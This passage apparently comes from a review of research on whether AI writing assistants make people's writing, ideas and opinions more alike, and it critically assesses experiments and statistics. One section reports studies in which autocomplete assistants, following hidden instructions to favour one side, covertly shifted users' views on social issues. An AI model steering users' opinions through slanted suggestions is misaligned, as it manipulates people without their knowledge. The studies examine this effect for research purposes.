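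A simple comparison of averages can also mistake an old trend for a new effect. If essays had been growing more alike since 2015, those from 2024 would be more alike than those from 2021 even if nobody had used AI. An interrupted time-series analysis tries to separate the two by fitting a line with a possible break at the release date:

similarity = a + b × time + c × after + d × after × (time since release)

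Here "after" is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) looks for such changes in more than 600,000 abstracts, and finds that trends in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure changed after 2022. Abstracts increasingly used longer words and became harder to read. But a shift in the average abstract doesn't show that abstracts became more alike, and the paper lists translation tools and new editing practices as other possible causes of the shift.

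*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) measured repeated phrasing in papers from CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, then ranged from 0.42% to 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. This rise began three conferences before any author could have used tools like ChatGPT, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, so someone who compared only the years before and after ChatGPT might well have blamed AI by mistake. Boilerplate also distorted the counts. In 2020, the most widely shared phrases came from a copyright notice that appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled.

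In *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?*, Medzerian (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 academic papers, local news articles and Reddit posts. They found that the range of complexity in the texts narrowed, and that the change first became noticeable in November 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so hardly anything published that November can have involved it. Either the date is approximate or something else had already begun to narrow the range.

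Field studies can also miss a real effect. If 30% of writers use AI, only 9% of pairs consist of two users (0.3 × 0.3), while 42% consist of one user and one non-user. Users' ideas could therefore become much more alike with little effect on the average similarity across all pairs. Overall variety could even rise at first. If everybody used to say "doorstop" and a quarter of people now say "red pigment" because an assistant suggested it, the group has two ideas instead of one. As more people adopt the assistant, "red pigment" could take over and variety would fall again. The result of a before-and-after comparison depends on how many people were using AI at the time, which researchers rarely know.

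### Converging on American English

Liu Xia also describes an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha with Indian and American writers. When the participants used AI autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types, their writing became more similar within each country. The Indian participants also wrote more like the Americans, and descriptions of traditions such as Diwali became generic.

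Homogenization can make writers within a group more alike or make groups more like each other, and an overall score mixes the two. For two groups of equal size, total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages. Suppose Indian writers average 0 and American writers average 4 on some scale of style, with a variance of 3 inside each group. The total is 3 + 4 = 7. If the Indian average moves to 2 and the Americans don't change, the total falls to 3 + 1 = 4, although the Indian writers still differ from each other as much as before. An evaluation that reported only the total would not show that the whole drop came from Indian writers moving toward the American average.

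Scientific writing may be moving in the same direction. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) finds that after ChatGPT's release, papers from other countries that showed signs of AI use moved closer to the style of American papers. The shift appeared across scientific fields, and there was no sign of it before the release, which makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The shift was small, partly because average similarity was already above 0.8. The researchers identified AI use by vocabulary, so they selected papers partly for how they were written. If recent American papers contain more of the same words, some of the convergence may come from how the papers were selected.

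Many people use AI only to correct or polish text they have already written, and expect it to leave their own voice intact. When Sourati and colleagues had language models rewrite people's texts, computer models that infer an author's traits became about 6% less accurate, according to Medzerian. The rewriting must explain the drop, because the comparison was between two versions of the same texts. The rewritten versions consistently sounded as if somebody older, male, politically liberal and less empathic had written them. Of the kinds of writing studied, creative writing on Reddit lost the most variation and news articles lost less, possibly because newsrooms already impose a house style.

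### Rewritten student essays

Inoshita and colleagues' study of student essays shows how much the result of such rewriting depends on the instructions. One prompt asked GPT-5-mini to improve the essay, another asked for a stronger structure with counterarguments and rebuttals, and a third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored five structural features from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the variance of each feature changed from the originals.

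| Feature | Improve the essay | Strengthen the structure | Rewrite in its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The same model made the depth of argument more uniform under two prompts and more varied under the third. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people interact with AI and isn't intrinsic to it. Their table supports this for depth of argument, but not for the links within and between paragraphs, which became much more uniform under every prompt.

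They also show that the essays became more uniform in organization because the badly organized ones caught up. After the simplest prompt, the third of the essays with the weakest links rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the third with the strongest rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Few teachers would object to this, so a fall in variance is not always a loss. Teachers have more reason to worry about originality of structure, where the most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05 while the least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72.

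The large percentages reflect small changes in scores. The 89% rise in the variance of argument depth is an increase in standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.37 on a five-point scale. GPT-5 gave nearly all the original essays about 2 for depth and nearly all the rewritten ones about 4 for links, so the scale may be too coarse to show differences between essays at the same level. The essays also covered only two topics, and on one of them the movement between abstract and concrete became more uniform instead of more varied.

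Students who use AI themselves can reject a suggestion or argue with it. Inoshita and colleagues think these choices might preserve more variety, but that students might gradually write more like the model over a long exchange.

### Old models and short tasks

Studies fairly consistently find that people who work with AI produce more similar ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which Doshi and Hauser wrote with colleagues, describes this pattern in short stories, proposals for reusing waste, humorous captions and collaborative storytelling. The article covers its authors' own research, so it isn't an independent check, but de Rooij and Biskjaer's wider search found the same pattern. A minority of studies find that people with AI preserve or even increase variety.

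It is much less certain that today's assistants have the same effect. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5, and Padmakumar and He's essay writers used the still older InstructGPT. Of the 127 effect sizes that Holzner and colleagues collected across all their questions, 37 involved GPT-4 and 25 involved GPT-3.5. All of these models are several generations old. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system of AI agents that keeps a meta-analysis up to date, was built because findings about earlier AI may not apply to newer systems.

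Findings from one AI model may not apply to another. Holzner and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 raised people's creative performance by g = 0.59, while GPT-4 had no clear effect (g = 0.09). They had too few results to make the same comparison for diversity. Newer assistants could plausibly make people's ideas either more or less similar than older ones did. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations might give Ines and Carla different ideas for their bricks. But one with better ideas might persuade more people to accept its first suggestion.

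The experiments are also short, and most participants had little reason to care about the result. Doshi and Hauser paid nothing extra for a good story. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants could prompt, edit and reject AI text as they liked, and those who stuck closely to the AI's drafts wrote less diverse stories. Participants chose how closely to follow the drafts, so some of this may reflect the kind of writer who relies on AI. Still, it suggests that results from volunteers who want to finish quickly may exaggerate how much AI homogenizes the work of a novelist or product designer who uses the same assistant with care. Nearly all the evidence also concerns text. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's review contained too little research on music composition tools to draw conclusions about them.

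## Why do ideas converge, and when do they not?

People's ideas converge when an assistant gives many of them similar suggestions and they stay close to those suggestions. Both conditions are necessary. If Ines and Carla both get the pigment idea but Carla ignores it, their answers will probably differ. Their answers will also differ if each accepts the first suggestion but the assistant gives them different ones. Designers can therefore try to vary the suggestions or change how people use them.

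### Similar answers from different models

People's ideas might not converge if they used different assistants. To test this, Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three short creativity tests. Participants had to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of pants, write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before, and name ten nouns as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett preferred these formats to stories because a shared writing style affects a list of words less.

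The models' individual answers were at least as original as people's, but much more similar to one another. Wenger and Kenett ran their statistical tests on seven models from seven developers to make sure the similarity didn't just come from comparing versions of the same model. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that the researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish.

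One weakness is that the similarity scores treat each respondent's whole list of uses as a single text. Two long lists can have similar embeddings even if they share few ideas, because each list mixes many ideas. Wenger and Kenett report that the gap between people and models remained after they controlled for differences in how the two groups structured their responses.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, became known for a simpler demonstration. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers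 and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. There were also many rarer comparisons.

The "two groups" description was therefore wrong, but the answers were still very repetitive. If we drew two of the new answers at random, both would mention a river about 65% of the time (0.805 × 0.805). However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes the repetition look stronger than it was for most topics.

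Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common anyway. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20–32% exceeded the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. But *Artificial Hivemind* includes no human answers, and plenty of people would compare time to a river too. I think Wenger and Kenett's results are better evidence that models are more alike than people are, even though the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

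Newer models may have narrowed the gap. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ideas for student products with ideas MBA students proposed in 2021. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but the students' ideas were still more varied. Pooling ideas from several companies' models increased variety further. This is compatible with Wenger and Kenett's findings, because models can resemble each other more than people do and still differ enough that pooling their ideas adds variety.

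### Why a model gives the typical answer

Everyone who asks one model the same question gets answers drawn from the same set of likely responses. Dolan reports that Wenger suspects models from different companies also favour similar answers because they learn from roughly the same internet text.

Training on human preferences can make a typical answer more likely still. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward score to their choices, and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best solution for any two answers A and B is:

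new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β)

β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, which makes the odds 2 to 3. If raters find the familiar metaphor slightly better, with a reward gap of 0.5 over every alternative, and β is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The river then appears in 83% of answers. Nobody intended to make the answers uniform. The training turned a slight preference into a very common answer.

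Terwiesch and colleagues similarly argue that training penalizes unexpected outputs and so may favour familiar associations, but their experiments don't isolate this cause. Wenger and Kenett tested only commercial models that had already been through preference training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that training. Both causes may contribute, with shared training text making different companies' models alike and preference training making each model repeat itself.

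### People stay close to what they see

Doshi and Hauser's writers kept fairly close to GPT-4's story ideas. Psychologists call this anchoring, or fixation when an example stops someone from thinking of alternatives. It can be hard to distinguish from saving effort. In an experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026), GPT-4.1 rewrote people's rough ideas, and 18 of 20 sampled participants accepted the rewrite without developing it further. Some may have been unable to think of alternatives, while others may have wanted only to finish. Ideas converge in both cases, but better pay would help only when people are saving effort.

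A little arithmetic shows why people's behaviour matters so much. Let m be the chance that two people receive the same suggestion, and a the chance that each of them adopts it. If they decide independently, the chance that both submit it is:

chance of a match through the assistant = a² × m

If m is 0.65, as in the river example, and people adopt 90% of suggestions, two people match 53% of the time. If they adopt 45%, they match 13% of the time. Halving adoption therefore reduces matches by three quarters, while halving m would reduce them by half.

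People anchor on other people's ideas as well as on AI's. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), people saw examples written by earlier participants, and later ideas became steadily more alike. Adding AI ideas in that setting made the group's ideas more varied.

### AI examples that increased variety

Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited 844 volunteers, who submitted 3,414 unusual uses for a tire, pants, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the other conditions, ideas from ChatGPT replaced a few or many of them, with or without a label identifying them as AI. The human examples were the latest answers from the same condition, so one person's idea could influence the next person's.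 After 20 answers, the chain started over.

High exposure to AI ideas increased collective diversity. A diversity value from the condition with many labelled AI ideas was higher than a control value about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there had been no effect. The result was similar without labels. Low exposure had a much smaller effect, significant only when the AI ideas were unlabelled. Creativity scores, which came from a model trained on human ratings, did not differ between conditions.

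In the control condition, the distance between ideas fell along the chains by 0.39 points per answer on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a full chain. With many AI examples, it rose by 0.14 to 0.18 points per answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas interrupted a cycle of people copying one another.

This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's because their unaided writers worked alone, while the people in this control condition had just read six ideas from others. An assistant might therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise think separately, and increase it in a brainstorming group that has already settled on a theme. The volunteers could also only read the AI ideas, not ask ChatGPT to write an answer for them.

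Another approach is to give different people different suggestions. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* tried this on Doshi and Hauser's task, using 300 story plots generated by ten AI personas. The researchers checked that the plots were diverse before any writer saw them. Stories by writers with access to these plots were as varied as those by unaided writers, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when writers could see only one plot. In the formula, the personas lowered m, so writers could follow the suggestions without all writing similar stories.

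### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

Maier and colleagues varied the interaction instead. They asked 486 people in the UK to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some used an ordinary chatbot. The rest wrote down an initial idea and then worked with one of three versions of GPT-4.1:

- The rewriting version turned the person's idea into a finished proposal in one step.
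- The suggestion version offered alternative ideas, then suggested ways to develop the chosen one.
- The question version used analogies from other fields to arrive at alternatives, then asked the person questions about the chosen one.

Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results. Rewriting raised quality the most (d = 0.55 compared with no AI) but led to the least diverse ideas. The question version also raised quality (d = 0.36), and its users' ideas were much more diverse than those from rewriting (d = 0.76). In one conversation, a participant proposed using car cameras for video calls. After reading in the model's reply that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant developed the idea into a security system.

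The comparison wasn't entirely fair to rewriting, because its users could write at most ten words before GPT-4.1 took over and filled in most of the details. In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products for students costing less than £40, and everyone's initial idea had the same 15-word limit. The question version still produced more diverse ideas than one-step rewriting, but its advantage was about half as large (d = 0.39).

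The other versions also ranked differently in the second experiment. Suggestions had done little for diversity with car parts, but with student products they beat one-step rewriting on diversity by d = 1.04, a much bigger margin than questions achieved. However, the ideas produced with suggestions were no better in quality than those from people without AI. Users of the ordinary chatbot also produced more diverse ideas than users of the question version, again with no gain in quality. Maier and colleagues suspect that some chatbot users ignored the task's constraints in the first experiment, which would make their ideas more diverse but no more useful.

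So asking questions is not always the best way to increase variety. But of the three versions, only the question version led to more diversity than one-step rewriting and higher quality than working alone in both experiments. Its users also reported more mental effort in the first experiment, rating it 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting.

### Metaphors by native and non-native speakers

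An assistant can also leave the idea to the person and help only with the wording. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared the two kinds of help in an experiment with 318 native English speakers and 326 non-native speakers, who had 34 different first languages. Each person wrote four metaphors, about the most boring class, the most disgusting food or drink, the worst film or show and the messiest room they had ever experienced, all in the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

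One group wrote without AI. In the AI ideation group, people saw five complete metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing anything, and could adopt, change or ignore them. In the AI refinement group, people wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then offered five ways to explain it. The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the centre of the others its group wrote on the same topic, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

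| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideation made the metaphors significantly more alike, while AI refinement made no detectable difference. But people in the refinement group wrote each metaphor before they saw any AI text about it, so GPT-4o had little opportunity to change it. The experiment shows that waiting until someone has an idea protects that idea, but not what would happen if an assistant tried to improve the metaphor itself.

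The wording, however, did converge. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphors and explanations together, the refinement group's texts were also significantly more alike than the unaided texts, and their similarity did not differ significantly from that of the ideation group's texts. An evaluation of whole texts alone would have missed that refinement left the ideas intact.

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more diverse than the native speakers'. The gap remained under AI refinement but was no longer detectable under AI ideation. However, a direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant (p = 0.28), so these results do not establish that AI ideation erased it.

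Of the 228 non-native speakers in the two AI groups, 84 chose to work in their first language and have the result translated. Their metaphors were slightly more diverse than those of the non-native speakers who worked in English (0.421 compared with 0.427). Because people chose their own language, the small difference may be due to other differences between the people who chose each one.

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors on 100-point scales without knowing whether AI had helped. AI ideation raised ratings of aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native speakers. It raised ratings of novelty and surprise by nearly 5 points for native speakers but had no significant effect for non-native speakers. AI refinement raised native speakers' ratings by about 3 points on each scale but had no significant effect on non-native speakers' ratings. Non-native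 speakers who care only about ratings therefore have a reason to choose AI ideation, even though it makes everyone's metaphors more alike.

### Simulated writers

If models could imitate a varied population, a company might not need to recruit one. Dong and Yakura gave three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, a description of each writer's age, education, income, politics, first language and other characteristics. The models then wrote metaphors in each writer's place.

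Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including those that had used AI ideation. The most diverse simulation, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Diversity increased when the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their first languages and then translated, but Claude's metaphors were still more similar on average (0.528) than those of people using AI ideation (0.457). Higher temperatures also increased diversity up to a point. GPT-4o mini was more diverse still at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

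The task may have been especially hard to simulate because it relied on memories. A model can infer very little about the worst meal a woman ever ate from the facts that she is 36, Polish and has a degree. The gap might be smaller for questions that depend less on personal experience. The simulations were also not preregistered, although Dong and Yakura say they made every choice in the simulations' favour.

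### Where a person enters the process

Companies increasingly have several AI agents do most of a job and involve a person at one stage. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested this with 333 people and GPT-4 Turbo, using short stories that went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Stories written entirely by people had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for stories written entirely by AI. The table shows the results when people took over just one role.

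| Human role | Times a person took part | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |

Having a human write the plan closed about half the gap in variety between AI and human stories, even though AI did everything afterwards. Having a human write the draft helped less. These writers worked from AI plans, and their drafts scored only about 0.35 for variety, well below the all-human stories. They appear to have anchored on the plans, and later AI revisions removed some of the variety they had added. When people could only comment, the stories were about as uniform as those with no human involvement.

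Revising added the most variety, perhaps because no AI edited the text after the last human revision. But revisers also had two turns while planners had one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of going last from that of having more turns. Human revision also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four roles, 4.54 out of 7, although the differences between roles weren't statistically significant. Li and colleagues consider planning the best compromise. That fits Dong and Yakura's result, since in both experiments more variety remained when a person had the idea before AI developed it.

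### One assistant or two

People can also consult more than one assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write one argumentative and one creative essay, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote without AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as a general assistant, and the rest had both, each with its own role. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

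The key points in essays from the single-assistant group had an average similarity of 0.748, significantly higher than the 0.735 for unaided essays. With two assistants the figure was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so the evidence that two assistants help is only suggestive. Kumar and colleagues also changed both the number of models and the roles they played, so giving one model both roles might have worked just as well.

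People in the single-assistant group were randomly assigned a model from one of two companies, yet their ideas still converged, as one would expect from Wenger and Kenett's results. But more of the people who used two assistants reported feeling overwhelmed or confused.

### Algorithms and system designs

The same assistant can also have different effects on different tasks. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studied 20 programmers, who each solved two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. Each pair had one algorithmic problem, with explicit limits on running time or memory, and one more open system-design problem, such as planning a calendar application.

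With Copilot, the average distance between solutions to the same algorithmic problem fell by 44.9%. Saghi and colleagues excluded incorrect solutions, so the unaided programmers' mistakes don't explain the difference. On the design problems, the average distance rose by 15.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant and the direction of the change varied across the four problems. The contrast resembles de Rooij and Biskjaer's finding that defined problems produce more homogenization than open-ended ones.

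The algorithmic result is less certain than the percentage suggests, because only two of the four problems had enough solutions to compare within the same problem. Convergence on such problems may also be harmless, since a manager would probably want every programmer to use the same algorithm if only one is efficient. Across both kinds of problem, 32 of 40 solutions were fully correct with Copilot, compared with 18 of 40 without it. However, the programmers also spent significantly less time generating ideas with Copilot. One described a pull towards "the path of least resistance", and following it could matter more on problems with several good solutions.

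### What an evaluation has to score

These experiments make it hard to give a model a single homogenization score. Dong and Yakura used GPT-4o for both kinds of help, and people's metaphors converged with only one of them. In Maier and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 made ideas more or less diverse depending on how it interacted with people. An evaluation should therefore score a combination of model, interface, task and way of working together. A useful result would be "GPT-4.1, rewriting short product ideas in one step for individuals working alone", followed by the score and the baseline.

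Testing every combination of three models, three interfaces and four tasks would mean 36 tests. At about 100 people each, roughly the group size in Maier and colleagues' experiments, an evaluator would need 3,600 participants, plus unaided people for every task. Testing each factor separately would take fewer people, but it assumes that the effects add up, which they don't always do. The suggestion version led to less diverse ideas than the question version for car parts but more diverse ideas for student products, so an evaluator who tested only car parts would have ranked the two versions incorrectly for student products.

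A more practical option is to test the combinations that people use most. Averaging the results still isn't enough to estimate variety across all users. Some users ask an assistant for ideas and others ask it to polish their own, and separate experiments on the two groups don't measure how similar one group's ideas are to the other's. The evaluator also has to compare ideas between the groups.

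## Does the effect reach people's own thinking?

People's work becomes more alike while they use AI, but there is much less evidence that their thinking does. Researchers would have to test Ines and Carla without the assistant to find out whether their own ideas have become more alike. To find out whether their opinions have changed, researchers would have to survey them and compare their answers with those of people who never used the assistant. Researchers can find any one of these effects without finding the others.

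Similar texts can matter even if nobody's thinking changes. Sourati and colleagues point out that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease often show early signs in their writing, such as missing function words and repetition. An assistant that polishes their prose could hide those signs from a doctor without making the patients think alike.

### One minute after the help ends

In the divergent-thinking experiment described earlier, Kumar and colleagues tested people almost immediately after the help ended. During practice, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and another saw seven strategies adapted from SCAMPER, a brainstorming technique with prompts such as "combine" and "substitute". A third group had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for one minute before the unaided test.

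People who had practised with strategies came up with test ideas that were less original and more similar to one another's. Those who had seen ready-made ideas showed neither effect. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since the strategies were meant to coach people and the ready-made ideas were closer to cheating.

Ideas in the strategies group may have converged because everyone in it had learned the same technique. A teacher's handout on SCAMPER might have made ideas converge just as much, but the experiment had no group that received one. The evidence on similarity is also weaker than the evidence on originality. Kumar and colleagues measured similarity by drawing seven ideas at random from each group, 150 times. If their test counted each draw as a separate observation, it overstated the certainty of the result, as the early analysis of admissions essays did.

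A parallel experiment with 640 people used puzzles that have one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (it's "book"). People who had practised with GPT-4o's hints later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles alone than people who had practised without help (confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had been given the answers did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Kumar and colleagues note that the hints took longer to read, so the hint group may just have been tired. Because the test came only a minute after practice, it's hard to tell tiredness from a change in how people think.

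### A month without ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues waited much longer to test students without ChatGPT. Half of their 61 students used it on days 2 to 6, then everyone worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30. The table shows the results for a task in which students thought of unusual uses for objects. The novelty score is the sum of the ratings of all a student's ideas, except on day 30, when it seems to be on a different scale.

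| | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Novelty, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Average of days 2–6 | 39.7 | 21.9 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Day 7 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Day 30 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that students lost their gains in creativity when they no longer had ChatGPT, but their work remained more homogeneous.

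Both halves of this conclusion are uncertain. On day 7, the ChatGPT group's advantage in novelty was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The paper's text reports no difference in novelty on day 30, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage for the ChatGPT group (p = 0.038). The students may therefore have kept a little of the benefit.

The similarity gap is also odd because it doubled from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, whereas an after-effect of using ChatGPT should shrink with time. The tasks on the two days involved different objects, which might explain the change, but then another object might have produced no gap. The paper also measured how widely the answers spread on a map of their embeddings, and there the groups hardly differed on day 7 but clearly differed on day 30.

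The day-30 result comes from a single task in a follow-up survey, which asked for uses for a sponge. If even a few students in the ChatGPT group secretly used ChatGPT for it, their answers could have produced some of the gap. The reported significance (p ≤ 0.001) may also overstate the evidence, because pairs of answers from the same 31 students are not independent. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis also found signs of persistence in a small group of studies.

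### Unaided work in two newer experiments

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether individuals do worse after using AI, a question that is easier to study than whether they become more alike. In *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people wrote an argumentative essay and then, 15 to 20 minutes later, a second one without AI. The topics were banning private cars from city centres and moving to a four-day week. For the first essay, one group had to submit their own position and outline before using the AI, Qwen3.5, and then record at least one disagreement with it. Another group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes. A third wrote without AI.

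On the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than people who had never used AI (d = −0.28). People who had started with their own outline did not score below the no-AI group. Naaman, who studies AI writing assistants at Cornell, also writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

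The groups differed in effort and revision as well as in who went first, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences protected people's reasoning. The researchers also excluded 69 people from the no-AI group on suspicion of using AI, which could have made that group look better. However, the result held when they analysed all 900 people who began the study and estimated the missing scores. The instruction to copy was deliberately extreme, so a typical user would probably lose less.

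*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Participants answered follow-up questions without AI after finishing a task, and those with less education did modestly better if they had used AI for the task. But the questions were about that same task. Someone can remember an answer that AI helped them find without getting better at finding the next one, so this result doesn't contradict the loss in *Borrowed or kept?*.

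A loss of skill is also different from a loss of variety, because everyone's second essay could get a little worse while the essays stayed as different from each other as before.

### Opinions that follow the autocomplete

The evidence that AI can change what people think, at least briefly, is strongest for opinions. Naaman's group at Cornell has run several large experiments in which a writing assistant covertly favoured one side. In the first, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused, following hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or bad.

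People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Accepting suggestions to save typing seems unlikely to fully explain this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the view the assistant suggested.

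At the end of the session, participants gave their own opinion in a survey. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shifts were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one). Most people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those who probably disagreed with it, only 30% did.

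Sterling Williams-Ceci's group tested whether the assistant changed opinions simply by giving people arguments they hadn't considered. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports their two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that in the first experiment, on standardized testing, one group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list moved opinions less than the autocomplete did. Autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words.

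The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, and the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference.

It isn't known how long the shift lasts. Liu Xia writes that the autocomplete still affected people's opinions weeks later, but Dolan reports that the experiments measured only short-term effects. The "weeks" may come from the second experiment, in which weeks passed between the first survey and the writing, not between the writing and the final survey.

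Opinions can also shift without becoming more alike. Suppose opinions average 3 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves up by half a point, the average rises to 3.5 and people disagree as much as before. If everyone moves a quarter of the way towards 5, the average also rises to 3.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.75. Researchers therefore need to report how the spread changed as well as the average.

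Opinions would be more likely to converge if most popular assistants shared a slant. Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants pulled people in opposite directions, which moved the two groups apart. Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-3.5 answered surveys about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied far less than those of people from different cultures, and they leaned towards Western answers. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to push as hard as the ones in these experiments, which were told to take a side, but people use it for much longer than one essay.

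### Brain activity during essay writing

The best-known study of mental effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. According to a summary by Sourati and colleagues, the ChatGPT users had the weakest coupling between brain regions, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

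Weaker coupling during assisted writing isn't evidence of damage. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a paragraph does less of the work, so we would expect less brain activity related to writing, just as we would expect someone with a calculator to do less mental arithmetic. A test for damage has to look at people after the tool is taken away. Kosmyna and colleagues tried this in a final session, where earlier ChatGPT users wrote unaided and earlier unaided writers used ChatGPT, but only 18 people took part. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticized the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistent reporting of the results.

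The memory result is easier to interpret. People who can't recall their own essay probably didn't think much about it, and may not have absorbed its ideas. If so, copying from ChatGPT might affect later thinking less than working closely with it would.

### From narrower models to narrower reasoning

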